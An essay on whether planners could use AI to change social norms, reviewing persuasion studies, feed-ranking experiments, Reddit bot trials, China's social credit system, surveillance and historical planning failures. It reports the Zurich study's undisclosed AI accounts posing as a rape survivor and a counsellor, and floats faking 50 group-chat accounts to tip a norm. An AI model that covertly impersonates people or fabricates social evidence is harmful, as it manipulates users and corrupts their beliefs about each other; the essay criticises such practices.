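### What keeps a norm in place

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes the two beliefs that sustain a social norm. For example, a woman prefers to sweep the landing if she believes that most of her neighbours do (an empirical expectation) and that most of them think she ought to (a normative expectation). If she would sweep it whatever the others did or thought, she is following a personal or moral rule instead.

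A norm can survive after most people have privately stopped supporting it. Suppose all ten households on a staircase want parties to end at eleven, but each thinks the other nine enjoy the noise. Nobody complains, and everyone takes the silence as proof that the others don't mind. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* gives the example of students who overestimate how accepted binge drinking is and drink to fit in, despite their own discomfort.

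When people underestimate how many others share their view, a designer can simply tell them the truth. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most of the young married men surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the real figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Some months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

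Results are often more modest. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reports that norm campaigns about drinking, smoking and sex had only small effects on behaviour. Publishing a true figure also helps only if the hidden majority exists. If most residents on the staircase enjoy the parties, publishing that fact will make the one family that wants to sleep even less likely to complain.

### How many people it takes

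When no hidden majority exists, a determined minority may still change a norm. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, the software paired members at random, showed both the same face and asked them to name it. Each pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in people who always used a different one. When these newcomers made up less than about 25% of the group, the old name survived. At about 25% or more, most of the group switched.

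A committed minority of a quarter can be enough to change which name a group uses, because people judge by the few others they have met lately. Suppose each player uses whichever name came up most often in her last five rounds. If 15% of the people she meets are committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, she will use the new name about 3% of the time. If 25% are committed, she will use it about 10% of the time. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a change that would die out with one minority can spread with a slightly larger one.

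The 25% figure is probably a poor guide to other norms. The players in that experiment had no reason to prefer either name, and they were paid to agree. In Centola's model, the threshold depends on how far back people remember. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) made the old norm increasingly harmful to the players, and many groups still kept it. When players could set the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high. A norm about who cares for an elderly parent also involves money, religion and family history, none of which matters when people are naming a face.

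If the figure did hold in a community of 150, the planners of the invented city would need 38 committed residents. They might be tempted to fake these residents instead, by adding 50 software accounts to the community's group chat. The fake accounts would then make up a quarter of the chat's 200 members.

### Persuading people one at a time

Persuading residents through conversation would be more honest, and chatbots seem to be better at it than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows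 the change in agreement relative to that group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their messages became longer and contained more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

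The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuasiveness was closely related to the number of claims, and less closely to the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, so a city that persuaded its residents this way would have to make sure its own claims were accurate.

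In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21p, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7p.

Most of these changes did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. Changes in attitudes closer to social norms may fade even faster. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to discuss transgender rights with Americans in terms of each person's own moral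 values. Support rose, but the gains had shrunk a week later.

A planner could keep the conversations going for years, but nobody knows whether the effects would accumulate. More fundamentally, these experiments did not test whether norms changed. They measured what people thought about an issue, and in one case what they gave, but not what they believed their neighbours thought. A chatbot could privately convince all ten households that parties should end at eleven and still leave each one sure that the other nine disagreed.

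A message that everyone can see may do better, because each person knows that others have seen it too. This could partly explain what Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, although they did not test this explanation. They chose 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with posts attacking ethnic groups, and for 20 weeks targeted a random half with advertisements in which Nigerian celebrities spoke against hatred. The campaign used no chatbot. Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5% in the targeted half, or by an estimated 5.5% among the users who received an advertisement. About three quarters of the reduction lasted through the following four months.

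The effect was small, but it was a change in behaviour, and it lasted much better than the chatbots' effect on attitudes. However, the targeted users also posted 4.6% less overall, so they may have spent less time on X without becoming any less hateful while there. The reduction in hateful posts was clear only among users whose posts had been less hateful to begin with.

### Changing what people see of each other

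A social media feed affects who a user hears from, and so affects what she thinks other people believe. Researchers have mostly tested whether feeds change affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The first large experiments substantially changed what people saw in their social media feeds, but did not change their polarisation or political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In other experiments, they showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources.

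One possible reason is that the algorithm had already influenced its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Neither switch affected polarisation, so this cannot fully explain Meta's results, but it suggests that a planner could not undo a new feed's effects just by restoring the old one.

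The earlier experiments may also have changed the wrong thing. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* that a chronological feed is too blunt a change to have a consistent effect, since it moves hostile and reasonable posts alike. They targeted hostile posts directly. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users had a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they read. A language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hatred of the other party, and the extension moved these up or down. Polarisation changed by about two degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer".

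Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly gave 9,386 people either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up, and one also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes. Taken together, the five reduced the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees, which offsets about two and a half years of growth at the recent decades' average of 0.6 degrees a year.

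The effect was real but small, and largely confined to feelings about the parties. The feeds did not detectably change users' empathy for the other side or their beliefs about how much support political violence had. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its feed for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and a platform-wide change would lead people to adapt their posts to the new ranking. That is plausible, but writers might also learn to make hostile posts look constructive.

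In the experiment most relevant to a designer of norms, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) asked people what they thought others found acceptable. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used the social network Bluesky. Each participant had one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by how much reaction they were likely to get, as the big platforms do. The second was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

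The reaction-based feed made users about 5 points less accurate about what others considered appropriate. After the election, it contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological feed and raised users' estimates of how much their network disliked the other party by about 4.5 points.

Surprisingly, users who saw more toxic posts underestimated how much their network tolerated them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Brady suspects that they also saw the angry replies and took these as a sign of disapproval. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) quotes him describing the opposite error, but the summary of the paper's findings agrees with Kellogg. A planner who assumed that hiding bad behaviour always makes it seem less normal would have been wrong here.

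The feed that made extreme users less prominent helped people judge more accurately what others found appropriate, and they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the reaction-based feed did. But none of the feeds clearly changed what users posted, liked or shared. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with a toxic post, so there was little of this behaviour to change.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Reaction-based feeds made participants overestimate how common emotional and moralising political posts were, and this was associated with a stronger intention to write such posts themselves. A "bridging" feed, designed to favour posts that appeal across political divides, reduced the overestimate but led people to underestimate how common some of these posts were.

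Even measuring such errors is difficult. One of Brady and colleagues' referees pointed out that a feed might change what people themselves find acceptable as well as what they think others accept. If a feed makes everyone more tolerant of insults and everyone notices, their perceptions stay accurate while the norm gets worse, and a planner who tracked only accuracy would miss the change.

### Bots and chatbots in real communities

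In the laboratory networks, bots changed people's behaviour by offering them new partners. Two experiments on Reddit tested whether software can change what people do just by communicating with them.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the volunteer moderators of seven large Reddit communities. They wrote to people whose comments moderators had removed as toxic and invited them to talk to a chatbot about it. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part. Some chatbots told stories, some appealed to the community's norms and some encouraged people to reflect on what they had done. A control group agreed to take part but had no conversation.

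About 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some extent when talking to a chatbot, and some expressed remorse. A similar share of the conversations included hostility. But over the next month, people who had talked to a chatbot did not behave significantly better than the control group, whichever approach the chatbot used.

People who had been more hostile in the past had less positive conversations, so the chatbots may have got through mainly to those who were unlikely to offend again anyway. The trial ran in 2023 and 2024, and current models might be more persuasive. I would not make too much of their absence from the trial, though, because it mainly revealed a gap between what people say in a conversation and what they do afterwards, and a more eloquent chatbot might only widen that gap.

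Praise from bots has not done better. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small public awards to fairly new users for ordinary posts. The award came from an account that either looked human or announced it was a bot. A short message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the post had won a lottery. The combinations of account and message, plus a control group that received nothing, made nine conditions, with 2,442 observations in total.

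None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. People who won a bot's lottery posted less than the control group, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, so the difference may be due to chance. Recipients were more likely to reply to the account that looked human. A one-line message is a weak test of what bots can do, but it is the kind of encouragement a city could most easily automate.

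### Influence without consent

Foote and colleagues asked the moderators of 58 communities for permission and worked only with the seven that agreed. Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask for permission before running AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months from November 2024. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, software first guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts.

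The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The team had claimed in a draft that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, but the draft never went through peer review.

One objection to such experiments is that hidden influence bypasses a person's judgement. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. People can allow for a motive, such as a salesman's commission, only if they know about it. The Zurich accounts gave arguments that readers were free to reject, so they did not bypass judgement completely. But it is sensible to give extra weight to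 a survivor's experience, and the accounts exploited readers who did so.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of "nudges", has a well-known reply to objections of this general kind. Nudges steer people without removing any of their options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) sets out Sunstein's argument that such influence is unavoidable, because the enrolment form must have some default and either default will affect how many people join. If so, it makes little sense to object to influence as such.

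Koralus answers that even if influence is unavoidable, nobody has to design it. Many old cities, for example, have layouts that nobody planned, and it would be confusing to call them urban planning. He also doubts that framing affects most choices very much, and warns that constant steering by AI could turn mild paternalism into a soft totalitarianism in which people no longer set their own priorities. He would prefer AI that asks people questions and helps them reason.

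Sunstein's argument applies better to feeds than to chatbots that try to persuade people. A feed has to put posts in some order, and even a chronological feed favours people who post often, so it is reasonable to ask which order is best and who should choose it. But nobody has to send a chatbot to argue with a stranger or pretend that it is a trauma counsellor. Sunstein also says that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation, so his argument does not justify an experiment like Zurich's.

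Deception is a particular problem when the aim is to change a norm. If Bicchieri is right, people follow a norm because of what they believe about each other, so the 50 invented neighbours in the group chat would give residents false evidence about one another. A resident who found out would have reason to doubt every other sign of what her neighbours thought, including the true ones. The Saudi men learned something accurate, and the effect did not depend on hiding anything from them.

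Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but they cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. A designer may therefore lose little influence by disclosing the use of AI, which removes one excuse for secrecy. But a label may also give people little protection, so they need a way to refuse the conversation as well.

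### Change that nobody designed

Norms and opinions also shift when nobody is trying to change them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and a few companies make most of the models behind them. If the models share certain habits, users may pick up those habits.

The evidence is clearest for language. Yakura and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of recordings, including academic talks, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some may have been reading scripts written with a chatbot's help, so the change in spontaneous speech could be smaller.

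Writing also becomes more alike in content. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, let some people use AI-generated ideas for a very short story. Readers rated those stories as more creative, but the stories resembled each other more than the ones people wrote unaided. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but together their choices made the stories less varied, much as individual choices about where to live add up to segregation in Schelling's neighbourhoods.

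The convergence may also favour some cultures over others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. When an AI suggested how to finish their sentences, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, even though no official had planned this.

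It is less clear that chatbots make opinions more alike. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side, and their posts and later survey answers moved towards that side. If most people used assistants with the same slant, their opinions would presumably converge. But the researchers chose the slant in this study, whereas everyday chatbots often avoid taking sides or agree with the user, and that agreement could push people further apart.

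Persuasion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, but this is only limited reassurance, because their participants had a few conversations and many people now consult a chatbot daily. To measure the effect of daily use, researchers would have to track the opinions of heavy and light users for years. They would also have to account for self-selection, since people who choose to rely on a chatbot probably differed from the others before they started.

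## Getting people to comply with a design

A planner who cannot persuade people to accept a plan can still try to make them obey it. In the past this took many clerks to keep the registers and police to enforce the orders, and the governed had to do at least some of what officials told them. Any of these people could withhold their effort, as Tanzania's farmers did on the communal fields. AI could make a planner less dependent on all of them.

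### Resistance without rebellion

People without power rarely rebel, because rebels usually lose. Scott, in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, describes how they instead work slowly, pretend not to understand, hide part of the harvest or desert. Each act is too small to attract much attention, but together they can ruin a policy. Scott cites an estimate that as many as 250,000 men deserted from the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War, although nobody organised them.

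He saw the same thing in the Malaysian villages where he did his research. Muslim farmers there traditionally gave a tenth of their harvest as a religious tithe. This was local and voluntary until 1960, when the provincial authorities took over collection and required farmers to register their land and yields. Some never registered, and others understated their acreage or delivered rice mixed with straw and stones. In a local sample, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required, or under 2% of the harvest. There were no riots or petitions, so the authorities had no leaders to arrest.

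A satellite could now estimate each farmer's yield and expose most of the cheating. But the authorities already knew enough to prosecute thousands of farmers. Scott thinks they held back because the ruling party had to compete for Muslim votes. Elections protected these farmers at least as much as the lack of accurate figures did.

Officials often take part in the evasion. In Hungary in the early 1950s, the state told peasants what to plant and how much to deliver. Whenever land changed hands, some of it vanished from the records, and by 1954 an estimated 1.3 million acres were missing. Peasants also forged birth certificates, because households with members over 65 had lower quotas. Local officials helped them, since a lower quota was easier to meet. Scott reports similar cooperation in China after the famine of the Great Leap Forward. He argues that many of the 1978 farm reforms simply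 legalised what peasants and local officials were already doing.

In the Soviet Union in 1929 and 1930, peasants hid, sold or destroyed so much grain and livestock that the state could not get the food it wanted. Stalin responded by forcing them all into collective farms. Scott gives ten million as a conservative estimate of the resulting deaths. *Revisiting Scott’s (1985) Weapons of the Weak* quotes his warning in that book against romanticising such resistance, which he expects to have only a marginal effect on exploitation. His later essay is more optimistic, but the Soviet case supports the earlier warning.

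### What China's social credit system does

China does not give every citizen a score that falls with each misdeed, although many people believe it has automated obedience this way. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee traces how this idea spread through online commentary and parliamentary debates in Europe, along with a claim that people with low scores would face re-education. A single score was not part of the original plan, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) for the research institute MERICS. The government has concentrated on files that record whether people and companies obey the law.

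The myth probably owes something to two real schemes. One was Sesame Credit, a private, voluntary score from the payments company Ant. The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* explains that 5% of a user's score came from the scores of people in her network. The central bank refused Sesame Credit an official credit licence in 2017, and the scheme now does little. The other was a set of local experiments that gave residents points. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* describes one in a north-eastern city of a million people, where residents had a local score based on rules from 2019.

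The system that exists is a collection of lists and ratings:

| Part | Whom it covers | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | People and company representatives who refuse to comply with a court ruling | Public naming and limits on travel and luxury spending |
| Regulators' blacklists | Serious violators of rules in a particular field | Penalties that depend on the regulator |
| Company grades | Businesses | Different levels of supervision, and sometimes easier credit or subsidies |
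| Local points schemes | Residents of some towns | Rewards and penalties that vary from place to place |

The court blacklist is the part that most resembles the popular image. China's top court set it up in 2013. The court publishes a defaulter's name and part of his identity number, and airlines and railways refuse to sell him plane or high-speed train tickets, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026). By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people, and the ban had blocked about 27.3 million plane tickets, according to *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (Xinhua, 2019). Checking an identity number at the point of sale is easy to automate, but the ban begins with a court case and doesn't require an AI system to judge anyone's character.

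People still find ways around it. Cao reports that a debtor called Gu managed to buy forbidden tickets and made 25 trips abroad. With his own bank account frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his payment app and made more than 100 transfers. A court eventually convicted him. His evasion was much like the Hungarian peasants' habit of moving livestock to their relatives, except that it left an electronic record.

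The courts say the blacklist works. *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (China Daily, 2018) reports that 2.46 million people had complied, out of 10.59 million people and companies listed since 2013. That is about 23%, but some of them would presumably have paid anyway. In 2024 the list shrank for the first time in a decade. There were 2.457 million new listings that year, down 23.4%, and 2.821 million removals, according to court figures carried by the investment site Webull. *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the list shrank by another 5.2% in 2025 and that voluntary compliance with civil judgments rose by 2.7%.

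None of this shows how much the blacklist itself achieved. The courts were also carrying out a reform to clear difficult and long-unresolved cases, as China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) notes. A shorter list could also mean judges had become more reluctant to add people. A fair test would compare debtors the courts listed with similar debtors they did not.

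### Beijing's trouble with its own officials

A planner who wants one rule for everyone might learn more from the disorder of China's social credit system than from its penalties. MERICS counts thousands of documents that regulate the system but finds no clear definition of "credit". *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes how local governments and competing agencies each developed the system in their own way. The central government had the records and the authority but still could not get its officials to build a uniform system.

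China's cabinet, the State Council, has been trying to impose some order on company credit ratings. Its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) sets four grades for companies, from A to D. Departments must publish their rules and grade each company at least once a year. Companies can appeal, and can apply to clear an old offence from their record. Departments may not use a grade to reduce public services that a company is legally entitled to. By the end of 2026, regulators must also get rid of local company ratings that ignore the national rules.

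Other recent rules are also meant to limit what officials can record and punish. In April 2026 the government published a national catalogue with 13 categories of credit information and a list of 14 permitted penalties, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* reports that new procedures for clearing a company's record took effect the same month. But regulators are still adding blacklists, including one that starts in October 2026 and lists serious financial violators for three years, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). A general social credit law was still unfinished in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

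A 2025 Chinese guideline calls for unified rules covering every type of entity, according to a summary in Beijing Review. The rules would apply across China but would not score every citizen on a common scale. They might protect people from some arbitrary local punishments, while making the remaining punishments harder to escape by moving to another province.

### Facial recognition and protest

China's police also use AI in ways that have little to do with social credit. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether this reduces unrest. They searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition and compared these purchases with more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition.

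It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police may buy most where they expect the most trouble. The economists therefore looked at how unrest changed with the weather, since people are more likely to protest when the weather is good, and the weather does not depend on what the police have bought. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition. This suggests that the technology, or the policing that came with it, discouraged protest.

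The count of incidents came from news reports, so better censorship in the same places could explain part of the result. Even if the effect is real, people who stay at home because a camera might recognise them have not changed their minds about the government. City officials who used such cameras during a resettlement might wrongly conclude that residents who stayed silent had agreed to it.

### A state that needs its people less

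Surveillance makes resistance riskier, but people who resist quietly still have some power as long as the state needs their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if the state no longer needed it. The paper argues that governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and a company has a reason to make what ordinary people want because they have wages to spend.

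If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and more of the state's income would come from taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can give their citizens less attention. The change could happen without anyone planning it, if each company or ministry replaced its staff because its competitors were doing so. The state could pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

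This would remove the main penalty for a design that people dislike. If machines had grown Tanzania's food, farmers could have neglected the communal fields for decades without causing a shortage. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) similarly argues that elites would have less reason to pay for public education or support a basic income once they no longer needed the population's labour. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and recommends competition policy to keep a few AI companies from becoming too powerful.

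The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Many pensioners also receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. People can evidently keep some influence without being economically useful, as long as elections still decide who governs.

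Kulveit and colleagues reply to such objections that elections could continue while losing much of their effect. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws they could not understand, and companies with growing wealth could influence both policy and public opinion. This is plausible, but it also assumes that voters who saw their influence shrinking would fail to object effectively, despite having years to do so.

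### Staff who can refuse

Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. He cannot treat his soldiers too badly, or do too much harm to the families they come from, without risking a coup. In December 1989 Romania's army went over to the protesters against Ceaușescu. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI staff, if their operators controlled them successfully, would not take bribes or build a following. But they would not refuse an order on grounds of conscience either.

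Human conscience has been a rather unreliable protection. Some of Tanzania's officials burned down homes, and Stalin's government replaced many of the officials who took the peasants' side. The Hungarian officials who overlooked missing land were partly making their own jobs easier, and the same habit could also have ruined a good policy. Still, a plan that needs thousands of officials gives each of them a chance to delay it, warn someone or refuse.

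Developers could try to build this protection into the software. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. Such a system could resist pressure better than a human official, since it would have no salary or family to protect. But a government that controlled the system could retrain it, or change the law before giving the order.

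Copies of an AI model would also be less likely than human officials to split over an order. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 officials would refuse to evict a family from its flat. The others would probably hear about it. If 1,000 copies of one AI model did the same work, nearly all of them might refuse or nearly all might obey. A reliable refusal would stop the evictions completely. But if the developers had overlooked this kind of order, there might be no dissenting officials to raise the alarm.

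A government with few human staff would still depend on power stations, data centres and chip suppliers. Carvalho suggests that large AI companies might one day be able to bring a country to a halt by withdrawing their services, much as workers can with a general strike. That could restrain a government, but a few executives, possibly in another country, would decide whether to do it. This would help residents who opposed the plan only if those executives opposed it too. A state that owned its own computers and power supply would be even less vulnerable to this pressure.

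Rival powers may also help. Opposition parties protected the farmers Scott describes, and other countries can take in people who want to leave. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push each of them towards more automation, and refuge abroad helps only people who can reach it.

China has made it easier to stop citizens from leaving the country. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, authorities can impose an exit ban of six months to three years on a citizen whose illegal activity abroad endangers national security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). Human Rights Watch objects in *China* (2026) that the grounds are vague and that officials can withhold notice of a ban. China's internet regulator says the rules do not target ordinary travellers with legitimate reasons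 for going abroad.

### Obedience and a norm people hold

The Malaysian farmers who cheated on the official tithe still gave rice privately to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest workers. Scott takes this as evidence that they objected more to how the state collected the tithe than to giving. The official tithe fell on rice growers, while businessmen and landlords who did not farm escaped it, and none of the grain returned to help the village's poor. In Bicchieri's terms, the private gifts followed a norm because villagers expected them of one another, whereas only the law backed the official tithe.

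People who merely obey a rule tend to stop when nobody enforces it, as Ethiopia's resettled farmers did when they went home. But enforcement can last a long time. Soviet collective farms continued for nearly four decades after Stalin's death, although Scott describes workers who kept shirking, hiding what they produced and putting their effort into their private plots.

Enforcement used to be expensive, which gave rulers a practical reason to want people's agreement. If AI made enforcement cheap and could also do the work of people who refused to work, a design that almost nobody accepted might last indefinitely. This is one way lock-in could happen, where the people living under a social order can no longer change it.

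Whether obedience is enough also depends on what the design requires. Singapore's housing board can enforce its quotas by refusing a sale, even if the buyer thinks the policy is foolish. The planners of the invented city want 150 people to look after one another, which is much harder to enforce. They could order a woman to visit a sick neighbour for 20 minutes a day and use a sensor to confirm that she went, but they could not make her notice that he had stopped eating, or care enough to tell anyone.

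## Finding and correcting the mistakes of a design

If that woman made her daily visits and never noticed that her neighbour had stopped eating, the city's records would still suggest that the rule was working. Any plan for 900,000 people will contain mistakes like this. The harm they do depends on how soon someone finds them and whether the city can still change the plan.

### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

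The philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote about totalitarianism during the Second World War, thought reformers should keep their changes small enough to learn from. He contrasted the utopian engineer, who remodels all of society from a blueprint, with the piecemeal engineer, who changes one institution at a time to reduce a definite harm, such as unemployment, and adjusts it in light of the results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his argument that a very large change makes causes and effects too hard to untangle. If a city changed its housing, schools and working hours in the same month and more children then fell ill, officials would not know what to blame, and they would have no unreformed district for comparison.

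Popper thought that utopian planners would also become worse at noticing trouble. Their plan gives them great power, and people with that much power tend to silence the critics who could tell them what is going wrong. When residents don't behave as the blueprint requires, the planners are tempted to "mould" the residents instead of changing the blueprint.

Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes Popper's description of the piecemeal engineer, who works by "small adjustments and re-adjustments" and compares the results he expected with those he got. According to Baruch, Popper also required that a government be able to return to its earlier policy if the theory behind the new one proved false. That is a strict condition for anyone who wants to reorganise communities, because a city can't restore a neighbourhood after scattering its residents, even though it can bring back an old bus timetable.

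The usual objection to piecemeal reform is that some reforms work only as a whole. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, all traffic had to change sides at once. If a city asked neighbours to share childcare without changing their working hours, it might find that nobody was at home to do it and wrongly conclude that shared childcare fails.

This objection is sound, but it doesn't go far enough to justify utopian planning. Sweden's overnight switch to driving on the right changed everyone's behaviour, but only one rule. Other countries already drove on the right, accident figures would quickly show how the switch was going, and the government could have reversed it at some expense. A reform can therefore be very large and still meet most of Popper's requirements. His distinction between piecemeal and utopian reform is also harder to apply than it sounds. While he was writing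 these books, Popper himself counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and reorganise the countryside. Officials merged farms into large communes, where peasants owned no land, earned no wages and ate in communal kitchens. The state banned private trade in grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. About 41 million people left farming in a single year, many of them to make iron and steel.

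Local officials then competed to report miraculous harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), a preliminary draft, traces how the claims grew. A commune in Henan reported a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare on 8 June 1958, and by late September Qinghai was claiming 64. The highest claim for rice reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, which no field could produce. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated their total harvest that year. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%, while Shandong reported about four times what it had grown.

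Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with so much grain. They cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, and exported a record 4.16 million tons as the harvest collapsed. Officials who doubted the figures had good reason to keep quiet, since Mao had already purged cautious provincial leaders and promoted enthusiasts. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the danger of famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao dismissed him, and the state took more grain from the countryside that autumn than it had the year before.

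Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960. The government dropped many of its extreme policies that summer, and in 1961 it finally sent large amounts of grain to the villages.

### How a fixed quota caused hunger

False reports were only part of the problem. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day, more than the estimated 1,871 needed for heavy work and healthy children. If the estimates are right, the countryside as a whole had enough food, and people starved because some places had far too little.

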